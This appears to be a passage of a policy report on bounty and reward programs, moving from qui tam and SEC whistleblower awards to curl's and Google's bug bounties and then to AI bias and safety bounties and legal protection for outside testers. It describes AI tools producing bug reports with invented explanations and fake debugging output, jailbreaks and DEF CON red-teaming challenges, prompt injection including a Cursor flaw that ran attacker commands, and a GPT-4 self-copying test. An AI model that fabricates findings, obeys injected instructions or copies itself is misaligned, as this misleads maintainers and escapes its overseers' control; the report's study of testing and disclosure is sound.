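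The government's powers therefore matter to the law's survival as well as to individual cases. Because the government can investigate first, take over a suit or have it dismissed, its lawyers can argue that relators work under the president's supervision. But the stronger that supervision becomes, the less a qui tam suit can do about fraud that the government would rather ignore. Defenders of the Act can also point to laws passed by early Congresses that let informers sue.

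The defendants had until October 16 to ask the Eleventh Circuit for a rehearing. Without one, they had until November 30 to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. As of early December, there was no public report that they had done so. In May 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear another case that raised the issue, against the drug company Eli Lilly.

Other appeals could still bring the question to the Supreme Court. Janssen made all three constitutional arguments to the Third Circuit in March 2026, but the judges appointed a mediator, and the case was still pending in October, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026). A medical practice in Texas has made similar arguments in the Fifth Circuit, where two judges have recently expressed doubts about the court's 2001 ruling in favor of qui tam suits. The Justice Department has joined that case to defend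 the Act. Every appeals court to rule on the question has upheld the qui tam provisions, but three justices have shown interest in it, and the Court needs only four votes to accept a case.

### The SEC pays for tips but keeps control

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs a reward program that avoids this constitutional problem because its whistleblowers can't sue on the government's behalf. They send the agency a tip, and its staff decide whether to investigate. If a person volunteers original information that leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC pays them 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. Congress created the program in 2010, after the financial crisis.

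The SEC whistleblower program is much easier to use than a qui tam suit. A tipster doesn't have to write a legal complaint or pay for years of litigation, and can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer. But if the SEC sets the tip aside, the tipster can't take the case to court the way the Janssen relators did when the government declined to join their suit.

Payments vary greatly from year to year. The SEC paid $255 million in fiscal 2024 but only $60 million in 2025, according to Constantine Cannon's *SEC Annual Whistleblower Report Confirms Drop Off In Whistleblower Awards* (2026). It rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, as Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports. By the end of September 2026, however, it had made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, up from 48 awards the year before.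 In *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, Smoak (2026) still thinks the agency has become stingier, though she sees signs that it strongly supports the program.

A few very large cases can account for much of this variation, as they do under the False Claims Act. The average award was about $1.25 million in 2025 and $2.4 million in 2026. For someone deciding whether to risk a career, the uncertainty of an award matters as much as its average size. The SEC decides whether to pursue the case and how much to pay within the legal range, and an award may come years after the tip.

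Tips also take very little effort to send. The SEC received about 27,000 in fiscal 2025, the most since the program began, but two people sent some 12,000 of them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for February 2026* (2026). Even without those two, the agency received more than 300 tips for each award it made that year. The comparison is rough, because awards usually relate to tips from earlier years and many useful tips lead to penalties below $1 million. But the SEC can reject a bad tip quickly and without a judge, whereas each complaint a data miner files begins a federal lawsuit.

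## Software bug bounties from 1995 to 2026

A company that runs a bug bounty uses its own money to pay people who find flaws in its products, whereas the SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects from others. In October 1995, Netscape offered cash and merchandise to people who found bugs in a test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser. Mozilla, which grew out of Netscape, began paying for security flaws in 2004, and Google did the same for Chrome in 2010.

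Many more companies started bounty programs after HackerOne opened its platform in late 2013. A platform takes in reports, helps sort them, settles disputes and handles the payments. The company chooses the scope and the size of the bounties, but the platform sets the rules on who may submit. In March 2016 even the Pentagon, which Maillart and colleagues call "one of the most paranoid organizations in the world," announced a program.

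### One report from scope to disclosure

On September 15, 2026, Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic reported a serious flaw in curl, the free software for transferring data. A malicious server could interrupt an upload in a way that made curl use memory it had already freed. The server could then fill that memory with its own data and, in the worst case, run its own program on the victim's computer. Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, describes the report and the flaw in *A UAF turned RCE* (2026).

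A report must first be in scope. When curl paid bounties, it excluded code it labeled experimental, and the team still rejects many reports about documented behavior. The flaw Tong reported affected ordinary uploads, and the report included a packaged test setup so the team could run the attack. At this stage, only the reporter and curl's seven-member security team can see a report, according to Help Net Security's *Behind the scenes of cURL with its founder*.

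The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours. Many organizations rate severity with a standard score from 0 to 10, but the curl team rates flaws as low, medium, high or critical. It rated this one high rather than critical because a crash was more likely than a successful attack, which needed an upload of roughly the right size, detailed knowledge of the victim's system and a particular sequence of memory use.

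Bounty programs normally pay more for flaws rated more severe. Until January 2026, the curl project offered $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). By September it paid nothing.

The maintainers shortened their release cycle from eight weeks to six and published the fixed version on October 14. They kept the details secret until then but warned Linux distributors and paying customers in advance, as Stenberg explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). On release day they published an advisory and a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalog that security teams follow.

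Many reports end in an argument. In March 2022 someone showed that a malicious server could make curl loop endlessly. Stenberg decided this was an annoying bug but not a vulnerability, because the programs it seriously affected already allowed transfers that never finish. The reporter, who stood to earn a bounty, disagreed. The curl project publishes such reports after closing them, so outsiders can at least check its reasoning.

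A reporter can also appeal to MITRE, the organization that oversees CVE numbers. In one dispute, MITRE contacted the curl project three times between February and June 2026, got much the same answer each time, and then agreed with the project. But MITRE decides only whether a flaw should get a CVE number, and the bounty's sponsor still decides whether to pay.

Google publishes a table of the maximum reward for each kind of flaw, and reviewers adjust the payment for the quality of the report and how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw. One report can reveal several bugs, but most reveal none (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025, *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*).

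### What companies get for their money

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) covers about three years of payments for flaws in Chrome and Firefox. Google paid roughly $580,000 in 501 rewards and Mozilla about $570,000 in 190, according to iTnews' *Study finds bug bounties an economic incentive*. That is about $1,160 per reward for Chrome and $3,000 for Firefox.

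Network Computing reported that the Chrome rewards cost an average of $485 a day and the Firefox rewards $658, while a single developer on a browser's security team would have cost about $500. That developer would have had to find a new vulnerability every two or three days to match the Chrome program. The study estimated that the reward programs were from two to hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring experts, according to SecurityWeek.

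That range probably makes bounties look cheaper than they are. The daily figures include rewards but not the pay of employees who read the reports or the time of hunters who found nothing. Still, the gap is wide enough that a bounty could cost several times its rewards and remain a bargain, if most reports are worth reading.

The data that Maillart and colleagues collected from HackerOne up to February 2016 also help explain why hunters leave a program as it ages. Each find made the next one less likely, and the rewards for later finds rose too slowly to make up for it. For example, if each find cut the chance of another by 20 percent while the reward grew by 10 percent, the expected payoff would fall by 12 percent each time (0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88). After five finds, it would be about 53 percent of what it was. A hunter does better to move to a new program, where nobody has found the easy bugs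 yet.

The number of bugs found grew faster than the number of hunters, even though each hunter could expect to find only a limited number in any program. Maillart and colleagues take this as evidence that people with different skills and habits notice different mistakes. They therefore recommend moving hunters between programs. A company that can't attract new hunters might get a similar effect by adding new products to its bounty program.

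*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) estimates that hunters respond weakly to higher pay. The standard measure of this response is the elasticity of supply, the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in reward. Sridhar's earlier Stanford thesis, also called *Hacking for Good*, puts the median elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2. At that rate, doubling the bounty brings in only 10 to 20 percent more reports.

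Google's experience suggests that this average leaves out something important. In July 2024 the company raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. They counted 957 distinct vulnerabilities from 487 people.

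The total rose from about 37 vulnerabilities a month to 50, an elasticity of 0.2, which is similar to Sridhar's. But in the most important systems, hunters found 20 vulnerabilities in six months, up from six in the previous 18 months. The average payment for these roughly doubled, from $7,417 to $16,626, so the elasticity was about 7. For reports of exceptional quality, the elasticity was about 2.

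Experienced hunters moved to more valuable targets, and a few very productive newcomers arrived, though the number of newcomers didn't noticeably grow. Because there were so few flaws in the top tier, the true elasticity could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 32. Google's launch of a separate program for its cloud products in October may have contributed, but two Google programs that kept their reward tables saw no significant change. A company with money to spend should therefore raise its top rewards first and leave the small ones alone.

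### Whether a find prevents an attack

A company benefits from a bug report mainly if an attacker would otherwise have found the same flaw. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models ethical and malicious hackers as racing to find each severe flaw, with only the first finder gaining anything. In the model, a larger bounty makes ethical hackers search harder and win more of these races, so the company pays bounties in place of some larger losses from attacks.

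The model assumes that bounty hunters and attackers look for the same flaws. According to Oyama and colleagues, the research institute RAND found that the chance that two parties would independently find the same vulnerability was under 1 percent within 90 days but about 40 percent over 14 years. Another study found that the flaws attackers exploit differ systematically from those hunters report. A typical bounty may therefore prevent fewer attacks than the model implies, especially soon after release. Bounties are more valuable for code like curl's, which people use for decades.

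### The hunters, the users and the rival buyers

Bounties depend on a lot of unpaid work. The vast majority of people who start submitting to Google's main program never find a bug there. Hunters take part voluntarily and may enjoy the search or learn from it, but they can't judge whether it is worth their time unless companies publish how many reports they reject as invalid or duplicate. The odds of being paid can also get worse without warning. Oyama and colleagues note that when more people joined one platform during the COVID-19 pandemic, valid duplicate reports rose disproportionately.

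Companies usually pay only hunters who report a flaw privately and wait for a repair before publishing. This keeps the details from attackers, but users who don't know about the danger can't protect themselves. The secrecy also gives companies less reason to repair the flaw quickly. Gal-Or and colleagues cite evidence that companies release patches faster once a flaw is public.

*Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy* describes these terms as a private system of rules that companies created through standard contracts while legislators and courts struggled with vague hacking laws. A hunter who thinks a company is neither fixing nor disclosing a dangerous flaw must therefore follow rules the company wrote. The contract could instead let the hunter publish the flaw after a fixed period, even if the company has not fixed it.

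Some buyers want flaws in order to exploit them, and brokers may resell the flaws they buy to attackers. Underground markets pay about as much as legitimate bounties, or more, according to research by Luca Allodi that Oyama and colleagues cite. Companies can't always outbid these buyers, because a flaw may be worth far more to a thief than to the company that has to fix it. Companies can offer legal safety and public credit, which matter to many hunters, but a company that pays late or argues over every report loses that advantage.

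Critics also worry that companies will use bounties instead of secure design. Gal-Or and colleagues find that a company with a bounty program can profit from releasing its software earlier, but they stress that this depends on its ability to check reports and deliver fixes. They see bounties as an addition to careful testing.

The browser study supports this view. Google and Mozilla spent nearly the same amount on rewards, yet Firefox had far more critical flaws. Finifter and colleagues attribute the difference to the browsers' architecture. Similarly, Stenberg acknowledges that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented the flaw Tong found, though he considers rewriting curl a monstrous undertaking.

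### How curl's bounty failed

curl started its bounty with HackerOne in April 2019. It first paid the rewards from its sponsors' donations. Later the Internet Bug Bounty, which raises money from large companies, paid them. By the beginning of 2024 the project had received 415 reports and confirmed 64 vulnerabilities, or 15 percent. Another 77 reports described ordinary bugs. The rest were worthless, but the maintainers could usually dismiss them quickly, as Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, and earlier posts on his blog recount.

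AI made bad reports harder to recognize. In December 2023 a HackerOne user with a decent reputation wrote in good English to report a memory error in curl and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes and found nothing wrong. He asked for an explanation, received a series of invented ones and closed the report that afternoon. In May 2025 another report included fake output from a debugging tool that appeared to show curl failing, and the function named as the cause did not exist.

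In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) writes that about a fifth of the reports curl received in the first half of 2025 were "AI slop", and that only about 5 percent of all reports were real. Three or four maintainers each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, though some had only about three hours a week for curl. Eight reports arrived in one week that July.

Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He banned people, but they could open new accounts. He also tried public ridicule, which helped a little. In one week in December 2025, the project received twelve reports on HackerOne and confirmed none of them, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of December 20.

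curl ended the bounty on January 31, 2026. The program had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000, or about $1,150 for each. Stenberg still considers it a success overall. Since the Internet Bug Bounty had been paying the rewards, ending them saved curl hardly any money. He wanted to stop people from sending what he called "made up lies" in the hope of a payment.

At first the project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The team couldn't publish invalid reports or discuss reports privately on GitHub, so curl went back to HackerOne on March 1, still without a reward. The reports then became much better. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15 or 16 percent described real vulnerabilities.

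If three or four maintainers each review a report for an average of one hour, each report takes about 3.5 hours in total. Dividing that by the share of reports that are confirmed gives an estimate of the review time for each real find. In May 2026 curl was receiving just over one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four or five times that of 2024.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
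| Reports per week | 1.6 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Confirmed rate | 15% | 5% | 15.5% |
| Review hours per real find | 23 | 70 | 23 |
| Review hours per week | 5 | 12 | 25 |
| Real finds per year | 12 | 9 | 56 |

The estimated review times would halve if each person spent half an hour on a report and triple if each spent three hours. Either way, a real find took about three times as much review time in 2025 as in 2024 or 2026. The estimates exclude the work of writing a fix and an advisory, which only real finds require.

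Each find took less effort in 2026, but the maintainers felt worse because they were reviewing twice as much as in 2025 and had about six times as many vulnerabilities to repair (last two rows). Stenberg wrote in May that he was spending almost all his days on reports and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

### Why the reports improved

The share of real reports rose, but the total number of reports also rose, to a record. If the lack of a reward had caused the recovery, we would expect a higher share of real reports but fewer reports overall. Something else must have attracted new reports or made them easier to produce.

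Better AI tools are the most likely cause. Stenberg says almost every report now shows signs of AI, including the good ones. These tools were already finding real flaws before the bounty ended. According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of December 13, 2025, AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

In an informal social media poll in April, the people running more than 25 other open-source projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him that they saw the same trend. Not all of them had just canceled a bounty. Because the poll was informal, it can't be used to estimate how common the change was, but curl was plainly not a special case.

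The move between platforms makes the reward's effect even harder to isolate. Reports fell in February, but Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of February 12, 2026 that the switch to GitHub might be responsible. Some reporters may not have known where to send their reports.

The bounty alone doesn't explain the original flood of reports to curl either. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties, but the number of reports they received stayed flat or declined slightly over the year in which curl's rose sharply. At a talk Stenberg gave in February, someone from a project that had never paid a bounty described a 600 percent increase in bad reports.

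Dropping the reward may still have driven away some of the people who sent junk, but the supply of real finds did not collapse. Companies that sell AI security tools have another reason to search curl, because finding a flaw in such a widely used program is good publicity. That incentive is much weaker for an obscure program.

The tools also kept improving. In May, a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, but the maintainers accepted only one, as low severity. In September, Anthropic's newer scanner led to the discovery of the high-severity flaw that Tong reported, one of the worst in curl for years. curl had 188 published vulnerabilities in May and 215 as of the early September release, and the October release added 22 more.

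### Google pauses its open-source program

On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty program, which covers free software that it publishes, such as the Go programming language. Google said that it was receiving a growing number of automated submissions and that the "vast majority" were invalid, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026).

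Google had run its open-source bug bounty since August 2022, with rewards from $100 to $31,337. Google still accepts reports about supply-chain problems, such as settings that could let an attacker slip malicious code into a project (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Some flaws may also qualify under its cloud program. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

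Google had already tried milder measures in March, when it complained about reports with invented explanations and reports of real coding mistakes in places no attacker could reach. It demanded stronger proof for some reports and stopped paying for certain minor flaws, according to Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs*. These measures had not been enough seven months later.

Google kept paying and curl did not, so the contrast between them is some evidence that money still attracts junk reports. But Google's program covers many projects of different quality, and the company may have stricter standards for a valid report. Google also relies less on outsiders now. One of its own AI agents has found more than 500 flaws of a common type in its web applications. When a company can run the same search itself, unverified AI output from outsiders is worth very little to it.

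### Ways to deal with a flood of reports

The number of reports in the queue at Bugcrowd, another platform, more than quadrupled in three weeks. Oyama and colleagues collected many of the rules that platforms and projects have tried in response.

| Remedy | Example | Whom it may turn away |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Cantina keeps the money if a report is spam or low-effort AI work | People who can't easily pay |
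| Reputation limit | Immunefi allows newcomers one report a day until they earn a reward | Skilled newcomers |
| Required proof | GitHub demands a working demonstration | People who can't prove a flaw without attacking someone |
| Automated triage | A program rejects bad reports before a person reads them | Honest hunters whose reports it misjudges |
| No reward | curl since February 2026 | People who hunt for a living |

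A small deposit can be enough to discourage reports that are unlikely to be valid. If a hunter's report has a 2 percent chance of earning $500, the expected reward is $10. If the hunter would lose a $20 deposit on a bad report, the expected loss is $19.60, so filing loses money on average. A hunter who is right half the time expects to gain $250 and lose $10, so the same deposit has little effect on the decision to file.

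At a reward of $10,000, the careless hunter expects $200, so the deposit would have to exceed about $204 to deter careless reports. The deposit should also rise with the severity that the hunter claims, because Stenberg complains that people label every report critical in the hope of the top reward. Stenberg rejected a fee for curl because international payments, refunds and complaints would create more work, and because it would stop some people with real finds. A platform that already pays hunters can handle the extra work more easily than seven maintainers can.

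Reputation limits are riskier because they can exclude newcomers. Most people who report a flaw to curl have never reported one to it before, and much of the improvement at Google in 2024 came from a few talented newcomers. The Node.js project, for example, blocks anyone without a track record on HackerOne. Immunefi's limit of one report a day is much better because it stops bulk submissions but still lets newcomers submit good reports.

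Required proof works best when a computer can check it, because written demonstrations can be faked, as the debugging output sent to curl was. curl already runs about 200 automated checks on proposed code changes before anyone looks at them. A platform could similarly run each hunter's demonstration on an isolated copy of the software and forward only those that produce the claimed effect. That would catch invented flaws, though a person would still have to decide whether a real effect matters. Programs would also need an exception for leaked passwords and similar finds, where a demonstration could itself be an attack.

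Oyama and colleagues model how strict rules can drive away experts, and find that companies with the most to lose from an attack suffer most. They also warn that a platform may not notice the harm, because the hunters who remain face less competition and succeed more often. The average success rate therefore rises even as the software becomes less safe.

They suggest a cautious test that a company can apply to its own records. A new rule has certainly helped if

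savings on triage and bounties > cost of an attack × drop in valid severe reports

If a rule saves a company $40,000 a year but leads to two fewer severe reports, and each attack would cost $500,000, the savings are less than the $1 million that two attacks would cost. The company therefore can't conclude that the rule helped. The rule may still have helped, because attackers would probably not have found both flaws. The underlying model probably makes such rules look worse than they are, because it leaves out worthless reports, which are the main reason for having the rules.

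None of these remedies helps when the reports are good but there are too many of them. In July 2026, curl accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with support contracts so that its maintainers could rest. They came back refreshed and knew of no emergency during the break. Since October 26, the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that volunteers can help check and fix them. Attackers can also read these reports, sometimes weeks before users get a new version.

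Stenberg would rather have companies that rely on curl pay for more developers. That seems the better use of money now that AI has made flaws much easier to find. Google kept its Patch Rewards Program, which pays outsiders for security improvements to its open-source projects, when it stopped paying for most reports of flaws in the same software.

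## First bounties for AI flaws and the legal position of outside testers

Several years before chatbots became common, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* whether companies should pay bounties for flaws specific to AI. They also asked whether governments or charities should pay when nobody else would, for example for flaws in free machine-learning software from universities, and what would count as a patch for an AI system. They added that there may be no point in reporting a new weakness privately before publishing it if everyone should presume that AI systems are vulnerable.

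Two years later, many of the same people made a firmer recommendation in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), urging AI developers to try bias and safety bounties. A bias bounty pays for evidence that a system treats some groups of people unfairly. A safety bounty pays for evidence that it behaves dangerously, for example when it meets conditions unlike those in its training. Outsiders who noticed such problems often went to journalists or posted on social media, and Brundage and colleagues hoped payment would bring the reports to developers sooner.

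They warned that a poorly specified bounty could create perverse incentives and draw talented people into the wrong work. Suppose a company pays $100 for each offensive sentence its chatbot produces. A hunter who has found one weakness can earn $5,000 by collecting 50 variations on it, which is much easier than looking for a second weakness, and the company learns about only one weakness for its money.

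Brundage and colleagues also suggested that a developer might sensibly pay for a report of a flaw it could not fix, because an accurate warning helps people who rely on the system.

### Public contests from 2021 to 2024

In the summer of 2021, Twitter held one of the earliest bias bounties, on an algorithm that chose which part of a photograph to show in a preview. Twitter published the code and gave entrants about a week to show that the algorithm could cause harm. Judges scored each entry on the type of harm, its severity, the number of people affected and the quality of the evidence. First prize was $3,500, and four smaller prizes brought the total to $7,000.

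The winner, graduate student Bogdan Kulynych, generated artificial faces, altered them gradually and measured how strongly the algorithm favored each version. It favored faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other entrants found that it tended to crop out people with white or gray hair and favored Latin script over Arabic. These findings cost only $7,000. But Twitter had already stopped cropping most photographs this way in its phone apps, so we can't tell from the contest whether a bias bounty gets a flaw corrected.

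OpenAI's ChatGPT Feedback Contest of 2022 was less productive. Patrick Levermore studied it in a 2023 report on AI safety bounties for Rethink Priorities, a think tank. OpenAI received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits for its services, or about $7 per entry. One researcher told him that the entries added examples of known problems but revealed no new kind of failure. The researcher mostly blamed the contest's design and would in future ask each entrant for a set of examples pointing to one underlying issue, which would also remove the temptation to submit 50 variations of the same issue separately.

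In August 2023, more than 2,200 people tested language models from eight companies at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Each person had 50 minutes at a laptop and a list of 21 challenges, such as making a model reveal a hidden credit card number or state something false. Successful attempts earned points, and top scorers won graphics processors. Many of the methods that worked looked like ordinary use, such as asking the model to play a role. The event showed that many people will test AI systems for very little money. It was less suited to finding new kinds of failure, because the organizers had chosen the challenges in advance.

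The 2024 event was much closer to a bounty. About 500 people tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *FLARE-AI*, the testers received a document describing the model's purpose and limits, had to support their reports with valid statistics, and could take disputes to an independent panel. The institute paid cash for reports showing that its documentation needed to change. This applied the 2020 suggestion to pay for a better warning when a flaw has no ready fix.

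### How an AI flaw differs from a software bug

The curl flaw that Luna Tong reported had a definite cause in the code, and the maintainers could run her packaged test to check the repair. A language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers set during training, and its answers usually involve some randomness, so the same jailbreak may work once and then fail ten times.

Suppose a jailbreak works on 2 percent of attempts. A reviewer who tries it 20 times has a 67 percent chance of never seeing it work, so she may reject an honest report. She would need about 150 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it work at least once. If the company then retrains the model and cuts the success rate to 0.1 percent, an attacker whose software makes 1,000 attempts still has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Whether the flaw counts as fixed depends on how many attempts the company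 allows and how much harm a single success could do. A bounty for jailbreaks should therefore state in advance what success rate qualifies and how many trials the hunter must run.

People also disagree about which answers are flaws. A program that leaks someone's password is plainly broken, but a chatbot that explains how to pick a lock may be helping a burglar or a person locked out of their own house. Training the model to refuse would stop it from helping either. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) point out in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop improving abusive writing. The disagreement is partly about how much responsibility AI companies should take for what their customers do.

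Finally, one flaw can affect several companies. Some jailbreaks work on many developers' models, and many products run on a model that another company built. For example, if a shop's chatbot uses Anthropic's Claude, the shop can filter certain requests, but only Anthropic can retrain the model. The person who finds the flaw may not know which model the shop uses or which company to tell.

### A forecast from 2023

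Levermore expected bounties to do less for AI safety than they had for cybersecurity. Many problems would not be fixed until a later version of the model, so hunters would get slow feedback and sponsors could not easily measure success. The harm would also often fall on the public, which would give companies less reason to pay people to find the flaws. He still thought trials were worthwhile and proposed three designs.

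| Design | Who judges the finds | Largest prize | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public search for dangerous abilities | Independent evaluators, using published criteria | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Contest run by an AI company | A panel | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Vetted hunters test a company's private system | A panel | $100,000 | $260,000 |

Each would also take one to six months of staff time. The figures are rough. The $500,000 estimate assumes that nobody wins the top prize, so a single winner could triple the cost. Levermore still preferred this design because organizers of other AI prizes had told him that skilled people will spend more time on a contest with precise criteria than on one that depends on a panel's opinion.

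Levermore's main worry was that a successful hunter would do more damage as models became more capable. Professional evaluators had used a closed virtual environment to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself, but a hunter hoping for a large prize might run the same test on the open internet. Hunters might also spread working methods for phishing or worse. He recommended reviewing the danger every year and ending the bounties if it became too great.

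Alex Rice of HackerOne argued that well-resourced criminals would find dangerous uses anyway, so a bounty improves the chance that someone well-intentioned finds them first. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) go further in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, writing that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks." Rice's argument works well for jailbreaks, which exist whether or not anyone looks for them, if the company can act on a report. It is much weaker for an AI agent that can act on the internet, because the test itself may cause the harm.

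Levermore also feared that bounties would keep useful warnings from the public. People who post alarming chatbot conversations online sometimes get policymakers' attention, but a bounty might lead them to send those conversations privately to a company instead. OpenAI had not published the entries to its contest when he wrote.

In a later author's note, Levermore says that safety bounties have become better established and have spread further than he expected. He had doubted that people unconcerned about catastrophic risk would keep such programs going, partly because the programs seemed unlikely to be profitable. By August 2025, Piao and colleagues had found 33 bounty programs that published rewards for AI flaws, and the travel companies Priceline and Skyscanner were among the nine vendors they considered most supportive of AI reports. Most of the flaws these programs readily accept are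 ordinary security failures, which companies already had good reason to pay for. Levermore's warning about dangerous finds is harder to check, since a method that leaks from a private program may leave no public trace.

### Account bans and lawsuits

Someone who tests a chatbot for dangerous behavior usually has to break the company's rules. The terms of service at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies prohibited much of this work, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A company can respond by closing the tester's account or suing.

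Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied other people's work. The artist got no refunds and soon spent hundreds of dollars on replacement accounts, and Midjourney's bans also covered credit cards and email addresses. A ban can also end an academic's unrelated research that uses the same model. These reports come mostly from the authors and their colleagues, so they don't show how common suspensions are. They also leave out anyone who was too worried to start this kind of research.

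Two US laws create most of the risk of a lawsuit:

- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses a computer without authorization or goes beyond what the owner authorized. A developer might argue that a jailbreak does this, though it is unclear whether a court would agree.
- Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets companies sue people who get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works.

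When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, the company made a similar argument in court, alleging that the newspaper's testing of its models amounted to hacking. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover someone who studies biased or dangerous answers.

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for a safe harbor against lawsuits and account bans, with an appeals process for accounts suspended by mistake. The safe harbor would cover research into any behavior the company's usage policy forbids. In return, testers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details private for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

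A company that dislikes a finding has an incentive to doubt the tester's motives, so it should not be the only judge of whether the tester acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic were each the only judge under their policies at the time.

The promise not to sue is fairly easy to keep. A company can decide whether to sue after it has seen what the tester did with the results, and a criminal who ignored the rules would get no protection. A promise not to ban researchers' accounts is harder to keep because misuse-detection software can't distinguish a researcher from a poisoner who sends the same request. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and nonprofits could vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. That would help academics, but many bounty hunters don't belong to such an institution and would have to rely on appeals.

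A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal charges. It may be a crime even to possess AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, so a tester who saves one as evidence could be breaking the law. Only one of the 12 reporting systems that *FLARE-AI* compared gave guidance about this on its form.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbor in March 2024. OpenAI extended its existing policy to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal. According to Klyman and colleagues, several other companies indicated that they would not change their practices until the government made them.

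The U.S. government has done little to encourage or protect outside testing of AI models. Congress ordered the Defense Department to create a bounty program for AI models it was adopting, but only for security flaws. Researchers also asked the Copyright Office for an exemption from Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The office refused in October 2024, largely because the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not have changed.

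In March 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere all offered some form of safe harbor, while Inflection and Midjourney offered none. Longpre and colleagues described only OpenAI's as covering academic safety research as well as security research. By August 2025, 67 percent of policies that mentioned AI flaws included a safe harbor clause, compared with 18 percent of other AI vendors' policies. But a clause may protect only security research, so anyone testing for dangerous answers still has to check what each one covers.

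### What AI vendors accept

Piao and colleagues studied 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They took the names from lists published by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched bounty platforms, search engines and the companies' websites for a way to report flaws. They found none for 96 companies, or 36 percent. About 40 percent ran a bounty program, and 16 percent accepted reports under a written policy but paid nothing. The rest gave only a contact address.

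Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws. The first was Tripadvisor, which excluded its AI product from its bounty in December 2018. The table counts how often these policies accepted or excluded some of the main kinds of flaw. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as an email, so that the system follows them.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
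|---|---|---|
| Getting at data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Doing something the user isn't authorized to do | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but vendors clearly want reports of flaws that expose their customers' data or their own property much more than reports that the model gives dangerous or false answers. Google explained in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible." OpenAI wrote in its policy that such problems "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly."

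Jailbreaks are hard to fix, which is a fair reason to limit a bounty, but Google's argument that they affect only the user's own session is much less convincing. If someone uses a jailbreak to learn how to make a poison, the victim is a person who never used the chatbot. Anthropic has taken a different view and made universal jailbreaks the focus of a bounty.

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 publicly reported incidents involving 47 of the vendors. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the incidents, but only 5 percent of vendors accepted reports about such problems. This suggests that existing bounties do little about the harms the public hears about most. It doesn't prove that companies are paying for the wrong things, because journalists notice an offensive chatbot much more easily than a stolen model.

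Many other companies' policies don't mention AI. The programming tool Cursor, for example, had fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run commands, though its policy didn't mention AI. A hunter can't know in advance whether such a company will treat a report as valid, which lowers the chance of payment just as a strict scope would.

### One report for several companies

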